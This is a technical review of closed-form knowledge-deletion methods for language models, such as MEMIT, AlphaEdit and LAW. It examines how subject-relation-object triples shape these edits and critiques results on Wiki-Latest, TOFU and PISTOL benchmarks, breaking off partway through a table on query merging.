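# The limits of subject-relation-object triples as the unit for deleting knowledge from language models

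## How closed-form deletion turns a fact into a weight update

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast collection of documents to predict the next word of a text. It learns facts in the process. Given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", for example, it will continue with "Seattle". That fact exists only as a pattern in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the same weights also encode grammar, arithmetic and every other fact the model has learned.

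*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) cites privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR, under which individuals can ask for the deletion of their personal data, as a reason to remove facts from language models. Copyright holders and safety researchers also want some material removed. Retraining without the relevant documents would be the cleanest solution, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every request, so researchers in machine unlearning look for ways to change the finished model instead. Most unlearning methods are gradient-based, meaning they run more training, in many small steps, with the objective reversed on the material to forget. Closed-form methods instead solve a least-squares equation for the weight change and apply the result.

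The closed-form methods came from model editing, a related line of research on correcting facts in a trained model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) followed with MEMIT, which changes thousands at once. Both methods were developed to insert facts. Deletion came later, as an edit that replaces the old answer with no answer, and it kept the same input format.

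### The triple

A triple is a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). A template joins the subject and relation into a prompt, "Paris is the capital of", and the model counts as knowing the fact if it continues with "France".

A triple has a direction. "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" express the same fact but have different subjects, and Meng and colleagues, who developed MEMIT, state that it must process them separately. They also require that no batch contain two requests with the same subject and relation but different objects. They say the format does not cover spatial and temporal reasoning, mathematics, linguistic knowledge, procedures, or symmetric relations.

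### A matrix as a memory

ROME and MEMIT edit transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the outputs of attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) to each vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP processes each token's vector separately. In the MLP, one matrix expands the vector, a non-linear function transforms the result, and a second matrix projects it back to the original size. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the vector has 1,600 entries and the expanded version has 6,400.

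The edit changes only that second matrix, W. Its input is the key, k, and its output, Wk, is the value, v, which later layers turn into an answer. The two methods treat W as a lookup table, an idea that the ROME paper traces to work by Kohonen and Anderson in 1972. For any list of key–value pairs, least squares gives the matrix that brings Wk as close as possible to v across the whole list. MEMIT's derivation assumes that the trained W is the least-squares solution for some list of pairs, although training never solved such an equation explicitly and nobody can write down the list.

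To decide which layers to edit, Meng, Bau and their co-authors devised causal tracing, which runs the model three times on one prompt. The clean run records every internal vector. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the subject's tokens, and the model usually no longer predicts the right answer. The third run repeats the corruption but restores a single vector, at one token and one layer, to its value from the clean run. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, that vector carried information the answer depended on.

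Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The team inferred from this that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject once the model has read the whole name. In the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the MEMIT team chose to edit layers 3 to 8.

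### Reading the key, searching for the value

The key comes from the subject token, the last token of the subject's name. ROME generates 50 short random texts, appends the subject's name to each, runs the model on them, and averages the input to W at the subject token. MEMIT does the same at each layer it edits. Because every text stops at the name, the relation has no influence on the key, so (Paris, capital of, France) and (Paris, lies on, the Seine) have the same key. This matters a great deal when a deletion request covers everything about one person.

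The relation and the object affect the update through the value. With the weights frozen, gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model complete the prompt with the desired object when that vector replaces the MLP's output at the subject token. ROME's search also penalises any change in how the model completes "Paris is a", so that the model still describes Paris as a city. MEMIT searches for a vector at the highest layer it edits, then spreads the required change across all the edited layers. In GPT-J, layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

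Only the last step is closed-form. Finding the target requires an ordinary optimisation for each fact, and MEMIT took more than seven hours on 10,000 facts.

### The equation

With keys and values in hand, MEMIT computes the change to each edited matrix as

Δ = R Kₑᵀ (K Kᵀ + Kₑ Kₑᵀ)⁻¹, where R = Vₑ − W₀ Kₑ

- W₀ is the weight matrix before the edit, and Δ is the matrix to add to it.
- K holds the keys of everything the layer already stores, one key per column.
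- Kₑ holds the keys of the facts to edit, again one per column, and Vₑ holds their target values in the same order.
- R is the residual: the gap between the targets and what the old weights return for those keys.
- The raised T transposes a matrix (swaps rows and columns), and the raised −1 inverts it.

W₀ + Δ is the matrix that minimises the summed squared error over the old and new pairs together. If V holds the old values, the minimum satisfies (W₀ + Δ)(K Kᵀ + Kₑ Kₑᵀ) = V Kᵀ + Vₑ Kₑᵀ. The assumption about training gives W₀ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ, and subtracting this leaves Δ (K Kᵀ + Kₑ Kₑᵀ) = R Kₑᵀ.

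K is unknown, but it appears in the equation only as the product K Kᵀ, which measures how strongly the old keys point in each direction. MEMIT approximates this product by averaging k kᵀ over a sample of text and multiplying the result by a constant λ, typically 15,000. A larger λ preserves old knowledge better but weakens the edit.

For a single key k, with C = K Kᵀ, the formula simplifies to Δ = R (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀC⁻¹k). ROME omits the 1 in the denominator, so it matches its target exactly, while MEMIT only comes close.

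This works well for inserting facts. MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements for testing editors. After the edits, the new object was more likely than the true one in 98.9% of cases, or 88.6% with reworded prompts. The model was right about similar subjects in 73.7% of tests, down from 83.5% before the edits.

### A deletion in two dimensions

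Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. Let W₀ = diag(2, 3), which doubles the first number and triples the second, and let K Kᵀ be 0.1 times the identity matrix, which means the old keys use both directions equally. The fact to delete has the key (1, 0). Before the edit, W₀ maps this key to (2, 0), and the target value is (0, 0).

The residual is R = (−2, 0). The bracket K Kᵀ + Kₑ Kₑᵀ is diag(1.1, 0.1), and its inverse is diag(0.909, 10). Multiplying out gives a Δ whose only non-zero entry is −1.818, in the top left corner, so the new matrix is diag(0.182, 3).

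| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the deleted fact | (2, 0) | (0.18, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a related key | (1.2, 2.4) | (0.11, 2.4) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated key | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |

The deleted key keeps about an eleventh of its old output because the preservation term counteracts the edit. If K Kᵀ had been the full identity, the key would have kept half. The related key, (0.6, 0.8), has a component of 0.6 along the deleted key. It loses most of the first component of its output, but the second component, 2.4, is unchanged because the update removes only what lies along the deleted key. Keeping the 2.4 is correct if (0.6, 0.8) represents a different subject, but it is a leak if the model computes this key when someone reaches the same fact by another route. The equation treats both cases the same way.

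Old keys also affect how far the damage spreads. Suppose their first and second components mostly have the same sign, so that K Kᵀ has 0.1 on the diagonal and 0.05 off it. The first component of the output then drops to 0.14 for the deleted key, but only from 1.2 to 0.83 for the related key. The equation protects directions that retained text uses heavily, even those that also lead to the fact being deleted.

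### What goes in place of the answer

The toy example sets the target value to zero. In a real model, a zero from one layer does not stop the model from answering, because the other layers still contribute to the output. The usual practice is therefore to choose a harmless continuation and search for a value vector that produces it.

One choice of replacement for the object is the end-of-text token. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, give the example of editing "The mother tongue of David is French" so that the sentence ends before "French". They caution that this adds new associations to a model of finite capacity, when the aim was to remove some. They add that the keys of facts to delete, unlike the keys of new facts, already belong to K. MEMIT's preservation term therefore includes the associations that the deletion is meant to break.

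Another choice of target is a refusal. Li and colleagues reason that a model which had never seen the data would say it didn't know, so the target should say the same. In their tests, models edited towards a stock "I don't know" generalised badly to reworded questions, or gave replies that misled or ignored the person asked about. They instead had the model draft a separate refusal for each question before the edit, mentioning the entities in that question. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares dummy, incorrect and "avoidant" answers as targets. ROME with the dummy target came close enough to the benchmark's ground truth to count as forgetting, but most combinations of target and editing method did not.

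All these choices alter Vₑ alone. The key and the equation stay as they were.

### EMMET and AlphaEdit

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective, which is to preserve the outputs for old keys while giving new keys their target values. ROME imposes the new values as an exact constraint, while MEMIT balances matching them against preserving the old outputs. When restricted to a single layer and a single edit, the two score almost identically on a combined measure (89.57 and 89.51 for GPT-2 XL, 92.34 each for GPT-J). The paper also derives EMMET, which imposes the exact constraint on a whole batch of edits and gave results close to MEMIT's with batches of up to 10,000.

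EMMET inverts a matrix that compares the edited keys with one another, and the inverse exists only if the keys are linearly independent. Two facts about one subject break that condition when both keys come from the subject token. Gupta and colleagues suggest dropping such facts from the batch, and in practice they add 0.1 along the diagonal to keep the computation stable. With that addition, EMMET's formula is algebraically equivalent to MEMIT's with λ set to 0.1, which makes the close match in performance less surprising.

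*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) aims to limit the damage that builds up over sequential edits. It estimates K Kᵀ from 100,000 Wikipedia triples, finds the directions that the old keys barely use (eigenvalues below 0.01), and confines the update to those. Edits leave the outputs for old keys unchanged to the extent that those keys do not use these directions. A further term protects earlier edits. After 2,000 sequential insertions into LLaMA3 (8 billion parameters), AlphaEdit's success rate on CounterFact was 98.9%, against 65.7% for MEMIT, though MEMIT reached 98.6% on GPT-J.

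AlphaEdit's protection of existing knowledge can also block deletion. In the toy example, both directions have an eigenvalue of 0.1, above the cut-off, so AlphaEdit would find no free direction and change nothing. Real layers have thousands of directions, many nearly empty, and Li and colleagues rank AlphaEdit among the better editors for unlearning. Still, a fact the model knows well is more likely than a newly invented one to have a key in the protected region.

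### Does tracing find the right layer?

The choice of layer rested on causal tracing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing is a good guide to where to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one with ROME at several layers. If tracing locates a fact, edits should work best where the trace is strong. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%.

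Most of this concerned insertion, but the team also tested an erasure variant that minimises the probability of the true answer. Causal tracing was no more useful there. Across all variants and four editing methods, it added at most 3.2 percentage points of explained variance, and that maximum came from an artificial task built to resemble causal tracing.

An edit can work at a layer where the fact does not seem to be stored. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. This helps someone correcting a fact but should worry someone deleting one, because overriding an association leaves the original in place, and a measure based only on the model's output cannot distinguish overriding from deletion.

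Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, and they accept that ROME does better on average there than at other tokens. They note, though, that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence. Their experiments used short English prompts and no model larger than GPT-J.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) contrasts causal tracing, which looks for components with a strong effect on the output, with locating the layers that look the fact up. For facts about athletes, these are the layers where a small classifier reading the internal vectors rapidly becomes able to name the sport. The paper warns that editing the components found by output tracing may leave the fact open to extraction by other means. Nobody knows where a trained model really stores a fact, so checking one localisation method against another is circular. *LACUNA* (2026) addresses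 this with a testbed that assigns the knowledge to chosen weights before the model sees the data. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) held the data and the algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Models whose representations of forgotten and retained knowledge overlapped less gave better trade-offs under all three unlearning algorithms tested. This suggests that how much a fact shares with its neighbours matters regardless of which layer is edited. None of these results supports using causal tracing to choose where to edit, and it is safer to try several layers and measure the results.

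### What the triple supplies

The equation takes a key and a target value, plus statistics about old keys that do not depend on the request. It does not refer to Paris, capitals or France. ROME and MEMIT use the triple to obtain the key and the value. The subject determines which token they read the key from, the subject and relation together form the prompt for the value search, and the object is the answer to suppress and then test for.

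The update can at least be computed with other keys and weight matrices. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) applies the same rank-one update with a key that represents the relation instead of the subject. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to several matrices inside Mamba, a non-transformer architecture, which is possible because any linear map can serve as the memory. LAW, a method Wang and colleagues designed for deletion, takes the key from the last token of the prompt, such as "by" in "ChatGPT is developed by", so the relation affects the key.

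In the ROME experiments, edits generalised worse, spilled over onto other subjects, or both when the key came from a token before or after the last subject token. The key slot accepts any vector, so the method does not determine which one to use. The choice is obvious for (Paris, capital of, France), but a paragraph of a novel has no single subject, and a procedure has no object to suppress. For these, somebody has to decide where to read the key, which prompt stands for the request, and what the model should no longer produce.

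## Erasing 332,036 Wikipedia facts

Wikidata, the database of structured facts that accompanies Wikipedia, stores its contents as triples. An entry such as (James Gobbo, residence, Toorak) names both the subject and the answer, so nobody has to decide where to read the key or what the model should stop producing. Wang and colleagues used data of this kind for their largest test of LAW, so that test should be one of the most favorable for using triples to delete knowledge.

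### From the dump to the forget set

The team processed the latest Wikipedia dump into about 16 million triples. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite one million of these as sentences containing the subject and the answer, such as "James Gobbo resides in Toorak". This produced 332,036 valid facts, which they call Wiki-Latest. They then tested each model on the whole set and kept only the facts that model could already complete.

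| Stage | Items | Share of the dump |
|---|---|---|
| Triples in the dump | about 16,000,000 | 100% |
| Triples processed | 1,000,000 | 6.3% |
| Valid facts after rewriting | 332,036 | 2.1% |
| Facts GPT-J could answer | 40,182 | 0.25% |
| Facts GPT2-XL could answer | 26,896 | 0.17% |

So 332,036 is the size of the pool. The forget set was about 8% of that for GPT2-XL and 12% for GPT-J.

The largest loss, 15 million triples, is not evidence for or against triples as a format. Wang and colleagues were building a benchmark and stopped at a million, probably because of the cost. The rewriting step matters more, since it removed two thirds of the processed triples, and the paper doesn't define a "valid" sentence beyond requiring that it contain the subject and the answer. If someone had asked to delete all million facts, most would have been dropped before any deletion began.

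Keeping only the facts a model knows avoids needless edits, which disturb the weights. But the filter tries only one wording per fact, so it can miss facts the model knows. On CounterFact, GPT2-XL completes 3,680 facts in the standard wording, but only 46% of those when the prompt is reworded. If the two wordings are about equally hard, roughly 2,000 other facts fail in the standard wording but succeed in the reworded one, and the filter would leave them out of the forget set. The paper has no such comparison for Wiki-Latest.

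### Why deletion has no ready formula

MEMIT's equation fits a matrix to the old key–value pairs plus some new ones. For deletion, the natural counterpart is to fit it to the old pairs minus the unwanted ones. Let Kₓ be the keys of the facts to delete and Vₓ the values that training gave them, and let Kᵣ and Vᵣ be the remaining keys and values. The ideal update Δ to the original matrix W₀ then minimises ‖(W₀ + Δ)Kᵣ − Vᵣ‖², the sum of the squared entries of the difference.

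This is ordinary least squares and has an exact solution. Wang and colleagues reject it because nobody can recover Vᵣ from a trained model. A little algebra shows that the trouble goes further. Under the assumption MEMIT already makes about training, the solution works out as

Δ = −(Vₓ − W₀Kₓ) Kₓᵀ (K Kᵀ − Kₓ Kₓᵀ)⁻¹

The formula above no longer contains Vᵣ, so the only remaining unknown is Vₓ. The obvious approximation for Vₓ is W₀Kₓ, the values the layer returns now, which Wang and colleagues use later in their derivation. Substituting it makes the first bracket zero, so the update is zero too. Removing a point that a least-squares fit already passes through doesn't change the fit. Deletion therefore needs a goal other than the fit we would have had without these facts.

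### LAW's objective

LAW looks for the update Δ that makes ‖ΔKₓ‖², the total change in the layer's output for the unwanted keys, as large as possible while keeping ‖ΔK‖² / ‖K‖² below a limit β. This ratio measures the change for everything the layer stores, relative to the size of the keys. K includes the unwanted keys, so their change also counts against the limit. Like MEMIT, LAW estimates K Kᵀ from a sample of 100,000 texts.

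The main difference from MEMIT is that there is no target value, so any large change scores well. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the layer maps the deleted key to (2, 0). Moving that output to (4, 0), which strengthens the association, scores the same as moving it to (0, 0).

The objective also does not depend on how the change is spread over the facts. The highest possible total comes from an update along the single direction of key space in which the unwanted keys stand out most from the rest. Such an update could leave thousands of facts nearly untouched.

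The result therefore depends heavily on where the search starts. LAW starts from the update that MEMIT computes when it replaces every answer with the end-of-text token. It sets β to 1.1 times the amount of change this update causes and optimises from there, moving further in the same direction. In the toy example, MEMIT reduced the output for the deleted key from 2 to 0.18. Allowing 10% more squared change makes the step about 5% longer, which reduces the output to 0.09.

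Wang and colleagues also tried starting from small random numbers, with β fixed at 0.2. GPT2-XL still answered 88% of the facts it knew from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, and 92% of those from CounterFact. With the MEMIT start and the same β, it answered 0.1% and 12.6%, so MEMIT does much of the deleting. The team suspects the random start gets stuck in a local optimum, but the insensitivity to direction and spread seems at least as good an explanation.

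LAW's own optimisation uses the last token of the prompt as its key, but its MEMIT initialisation uses the subject token, and the final weights combine the two. No experiment in the paper separates their contributions, so LAW is weak evidence that deletion can work without a subject token.

Before editing each layer, LAW also runs the model again and continues only with the facts the model still answers. On Wiki-Latest, this step lowered the share of facts surviving in GPT2-XL from 24.0% to 19.3%.

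### What survived

The table shows the share of previously known facts that each model still answered after deletion.

| Source of facts | Model | Known facts | After MEMIT | After LAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | GPT2-XL | 1,212 | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| zsRE | GPT-J | 1,951 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| CounterFact | GPT2-XL | 3,680 | 19.3% | 10.9% |
| CounterFact | GPT-J | 5,702 | 20.6% | 3.1% |
| Wiki-Latest | GPT2-XL | 26,896 | 29.7% | 19.3% |
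| Wiki-Latest | GPT-J | 40,182 | 25.4% | 13.9% |

LAW beats MEMIT in every row, though two of its GPT-J figures are doubtful. The paper's main results give 0.0% for zsRE and 3.1% for CounterFact, but its appendix gives 4.5% and 8.6%. The appendix figures would still be better than MEMIT's.

On Wiki-Latest, LAW left about 5,200 facts in GPT2-XL and 5,600 in GPT-J, while MEMIT left about 8,000 and 10,200. Both methods leave a larger share behind when the forget set is larger, though the three sources also differ in content and the settings changed between them. For GPT2-XL, MEMIT's preservation constant λ was 20,000 on the smaller sets and 100,000 on Wiki-Latest, and a higher λ weakens the edit.

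Erasing the facts moderately reduced the models' performance on other tasks. Wang and colleagues average three tests that they describe as reasoning: predicting the last word of a story, choosing a plausible ending for a sentence, and answering school science questions. On Wiki-Latest, GPT2-XL's average fell from 0.511 to 0.503 with MEMIT and to 0.483 with LAW. GPT-J's fell from 0.656 to 0.644 with MEMIT and to 0.639 with LAW, or 0.632 if one averages the separate scores in the appendix. In their preprint, Wang and colleagues aimed to remove knowledge "without affecting the model's reasoning ability". In the published version, they aim only to minimise the effect, which fits these results better.

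The gradient-based baselines did much worse at this size. Three of the five reduced accuracy on GPT2-XL to zero, but only by destroying the model. Plain fine-tuning towards the end-of-text token left 4.5% of the facts and cut the reasoning average to 0.33. These baselines were fairly crude, though, and a stronger training penalty for damaging other knowledge might have improved the results.

The check on unrelated facts is the weakest part of the evaluation. Wang and colleagues built a set of 1,000 more Wikipedia facts in the same way and scored the overlap between the model's output and the right answer. The unedited GPT2-XL scored 0.085, and LAW's deletion of Wiki-Latest reduced this by about an eighth, to 0.074. The model could get only 8% of Wiki-Latest right, so it could probably get only about 80 of these 1,000 facts right before the deletion. A thousand facts that the model could get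 right beforehand would have made a far better test.

### What ten generated tokens can show

For all the survival figures, a fact counts as known if the right answer appears in the ten tokens the model generates after the prompt. This simple test needs little enough compute to run on 40,000 facts, and anyone can repeat it.

The paper's sample outputs suggest what counts as successful erasure. After LAW, GPT2-XL completes "Magnus Carlsen, who holds a citizenship from" with "Denmark" instead of the original answer, Norway. Asked which fictional universe Mister Miracle belongs to, it answers "None". In a privacy case, a false nationality might be as unwelcome as the true one. Wang and colleagues say later instruction tuning could teach the model to answer that it does not know, but they did not try it.

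String matching can wrongly count a fact as forgotten. The listed answer for Yago Fernando da Silva's language is "in Portuguese". One of the gradient-based baselines produced "about the Brazilian and Portuguese language", which reveals the fact, but a search for the exact phrase would miss it. A MEMIT edit can also pass the test if it makes ending the text the model's most likely continuation, even when the old answer is the second most likely.

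Rewording the prompt is a harder test, and the paper reports it for zsRE and CounterFact but not for Wiki-Latest. After LAW, GPT2-XL answered 12.7% of the reworded CounterFact prompts, compared with 10.9% of the original ones. The unedited model answered only 46.3% of the reworded prompts, so LAW left more than a quarter of that accuracy, and MEMIT left about two fifths. On zsRE, LAW left only about 2%. The difference may be partly because zsRE prompts are questions and CounterFact prompts are sentences to complete.

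Changing the task can weaken unlearning more than changing the wording does. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested models that had unlearned facts about famous people through gradient-based training. Training a model to refuse questions reduced the probability of the right answer by 58% on similar questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank problems and 5% on multiple-choice problems. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, reduced it by 49% on fill-in-the-blank problems and 20% on multiple choice. The drops were probably smallest on multiple choice because training had suppressed the tokens of the answer but not the letter "A" that stood for it.

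Wang and colleagues did not test whether this carries over to LAW, so the question remains open. A multiple-choice prompt still contains the subject's name, so an edit at the subject token might well still work when the task changes. LAW seems more likely to fail because it takes its key from the last token, and a multiple-choice prompt ends differently. Earlier work by Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), summarised in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found that facts deleted with ROME and MEMIT remained accessible in the model's hidden states and through rephrased queries.

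### Newer models

GPT2-XL and GPT-J were already old when LAW appeared. Wang and colleagues tried to adapt MEMIT, which their code depends on, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but MEMIT's success rate there never rose above 0.75, compared with at least 0.96 on the older models. They suspect the choice of layers, the editing strength or the text sample used to compute K Kᵀ, but they did not resolve the problem.

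No one seems to have done a closed-form deletion of comparable size on a newer model. The closest recent work, *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Its main experiments used the closed-form solution to delete 50 facts at a time.

The method multiplies the layer's weight matrix by another matrix that removes every output direction the old answers used, so the edited layer can no longer produce those outputs. This avoids LAW's vagueness about where the output should go. But the method is difficult to scale up because each deleted fact can use up one output dimension. GPT2-XL has 1,600 output dimensions, so deleting 26,896 facts would generally leave none.

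For 1,000 facts, Lin and colleagues switched to a different objective that adds a change to the weights, as MEMIT does. This objective also has an exact solution, but computing it requires inverting a matrix with d² rows, where d is the size of the model's vectors. With d at 1,000, that matrix would have a trillion entries, so they used gradient descent instead.

In a comparison on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the model initially gave the right answers to 1,000 CounterFact prompts an average probability of 22.1%. The older editors MEMIT and AlphaEdit reduced this to 13.8% and 1.4%, and the gradient version of ZeroUnlearn reduced it to zero. With reworded prompts, the probability started at 19.6%, and AlphaEdit reduced it to 10.2% and ZeroUnlearn to 5.1%. On zsRE, it started at 33.8%, and no method that kept the model usable got it below 25%.

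On GPT2-XL, by contrast, MEMIT had removed 95% of the known zsRE facts. The measures differ, since Lin and colleagues average probabilities over randomly chosen facts and Wang and colleagues count answers to known ones. Still, a gap this wide suggests that success on GPT2-XL is weak evidence of success on current models.

Insertion has been done at a much larger scale. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, inserted two million Wikidata triples with a closed-form method that needs no subject token. It combines the hidden state at the answer's position with the gradient there, which indicates how the output should change. LLaMA 3 8B gave the new answer in 83.5% of tests after two million edits, compared with 85.7% after 20,000. The team measured general ability only after 20,000 edits and found almost no change.

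Other editors fail after far fewer edits. In *MEMOIR* (2025), MEMIT scored zero on LLaMA 3 after 7,000 sequential insertions, and AlphaEdit scored 0.01. But Gu and colleagues measured 74% for AlphaEdit after 20,000 insertions from the same dataset, in batches of 100. How each team grouped its edits may explain the difference.

Gu and colleagues' result suggests that the number of weight updates alone is no obstacle, but it doesn't show that a model can lose two million facts, because an insertion can succeed by overriding the old answer without erasing it.

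### What the list makes possible

Nearly every criticism above depends on a number that exists because the request was a list of triples. Wang and colleagues found that GPT2-XL kept 19.3% of its known facts, and they could also list all 5,200 of those facts and run the deletion again on them alone. LAW's layer-by-layer check does this on a small scale. Triples also make contradictory requests easy to find. Removing conflicting entries cut CounterFact from 21,929 facts to 20,877 before any editing started. An outside auditor could run the same prompts on the same list and compare the results, without trusting whoever performed the deletion.

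Checking each fact separately is very useful in practice. If a regulator asked a company to prove that it had deleted something, a list with a pass or fail beside each item would be much better evidence than an assurance that the model no longer seems to produce the information.

However, an audit of this kind covers only the facts on the list. The percentages exclude the 667,964 triples that dropped out during rewriting, as well as facts the model knew only in another wording. The audit also would not detect when the model can still infer a deleted fact from others, which *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes as a common failure of existing unlearning methods.

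The triples that the pipeline dropped can at least be counted, because they are still in the database. A novel or a news archive has no complete list of facts to check against. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that they considered only triples, and write that removing knowledge on a large scale from plain text, where no triples are available, "might be more challenging".

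## Deleting question-and-answer pairs about authors and contracts

Unlearning researchers usually start from benchmark questions and reference answers rather than a database. Many of the answers are whole sentences with no labeled subject or object.

### TOFU and PISTOL

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, which GPT-4 wrote from attributes such as birthplace, genre, awards and parents' occupations. Each author is meant to resemble a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors appear nowhere else, researchers can compare the result with a reference model that never trained on the deleted ones.

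The team instructed GPT-4 to put the author's full name in every question and to make the answers detailed and self-contained. The name provides the subject that closed-form methods need, but the detailed answers are harder to fit into a triple.

TOFU also includes 217 questions about the real world, which *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) breaks down into 100 about real authors and 117 about general facts. They were meant to check for collateral damage, but they can also serve as a forget set because models learn the answers in pretraining. Many are already close to triples. *SEAT* (2025) gives the example "Who wrote Romeo and Juliet?", which has an obvious subject and a one-name answer. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) ran six unlearning methods on TOFU's three forget sets.

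Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, introduced PISTOL, a program that generates synthetic contracts. Each contract has 20 attributes, such as the signing date and the governing jurisdiction, and one question per attribute. Companies and people get random names like Empblq LLC and Jkeq Cyfz. The answers contain only the information to forget, because extra words would distort the usual scores, which compare the model's output with the whole reference answer.

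Some companies signed several of these contracts. In one dataset, company A signed eight, company B seven, and company C only one, with A. Qiu and colleagues found that the contract between A and B was harder to unlearn than the one between A and C in 14 of 15 combinations of model and method. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) found the same pattern after expanding the short answers into full sentences. Both studies used gradient-based unlearning, and neither tested closed-form edits. The same difficulty seems likely for those edits, since contracts that share a party probably have similar keys.

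### One answer, several facts

One TOFU question reads "Can you share the title of one of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's most popular books?" The one-sentence reference answer contains at least four facts, including that the book is titled *Artistic Authority: Leading with Creativity* and that it belongs to the leadership genre.

| Fact | Subject | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| (Hsiao Yun-Hwa, wrote, *Artistic Authority*) | The author | Other titles would also be correct |
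| (Hsiao Yun-Hwa, writes in, leadership genre) | The author | The question does not ask about genre |
| (*Artistic Authority*, genre, leadership) | The book | The question does not name the book |
| (*Artistic Authority*, popularity, among the author's most popular) | The book | The object is a comparison with other books |

An editor can avoid choosing between these by using a refusal as the target. The question is the prompt, the key comes from the author's name, and the value search looks for a vector that makes the model answer "I don't know". The calculation doesn't use the reference answer, so its length doesn't matter.

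The drawback is that the edit targets a response rather than the facts in it. "Who wrote *Artistic Authority*?" has the book as its subject, so its key is different and the model may still answer it correctly. An edit to the author's key can also disrupt answers to other questions about the same person.

PISTOL has the opposite problem, because its answers make clean objects but the subject of a question about a contract is a pair of parties. Each party, such as Empblq LLC, may have many contracts, so a key from the last token of the second name identifies the contract only if earlier layers have already carried information about the first name to that token. Passing the whole phrase "the contract between X and Y" as the subject would at least make both names available at that token. None of these studies established how well this separates one contract from another.

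### Editing real-world facts and contracts

Li and colleagues compared editing methods with gradient-based unlearning on both kinds of question. Their main score is ROUGE-1 recall, the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's output. Before any deletion, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) scored 0.82 on the real-world questions and 1.0 on the contracts, which it had been fine-tuned on. The table shows the scores after deletion. Successful deletion gives a low score on the forgotten questions and a high score on the retained ones.

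| Method | 40 real-world questions: forgotten | Retained | 20 contract questions: forgotten | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Gradient Difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

ROME and MEMIT wrecked the model in both cases. This is surprising for MEMIT, which had inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J with far less damage. One possible cause is that the team estimated K Kᵀ for MEMIT and AlphaEdit from only 1,000 samples to save computation, whereas Wang and colleagues used 100,000 for LAW. That can't explain the failure of ROME, which kept its default setting. But ROME edits one fact at a time, so dozens of uncoordinated edits accumulate in the same matrix.

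The damage from AlphaEdit was mostly limited to contracts. With 40 contract questions to forget, the model's score on the other contracts fell to 0.01, but it still scored 0.73 on real-world questions.

Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining and fine-tuning store knowledge differently. Another possible cause is that AlphaEdit protects only the directions used by keys from a general sample of text, and made-up company names may lie mostly outside them. If so, the contracts that should survive have no protection. Gradient Difference trains on retained questions while it increases the error on the forget set, which Li and colleagues acknowledge gives it an advantage. Adding the keys of the retained contracts to AlphaEdit's sample would make the comparison fairer and would be easy to do.

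The good result on real-world questions also depends on the model. After editing with AlphaEdit, the newer Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) still scored 0.52 on the questions it was meant to forget and 0.85 on those it was meant to retain.

### Merging questions into one edit

Li and colleagues found a way to make ROME and MEMIT usable. Each inserted fact needs its own answer, but many deletions can share one refusal, so query merging joins several questions into a single prompt and edits the model once, with that refusal as the target. The team tried this with 80 real-world questions on Llama 2.

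| Questions per edit | Edits | ROME: forgotten | ROME: retained | MEMIT: forgotten | MEMIT: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
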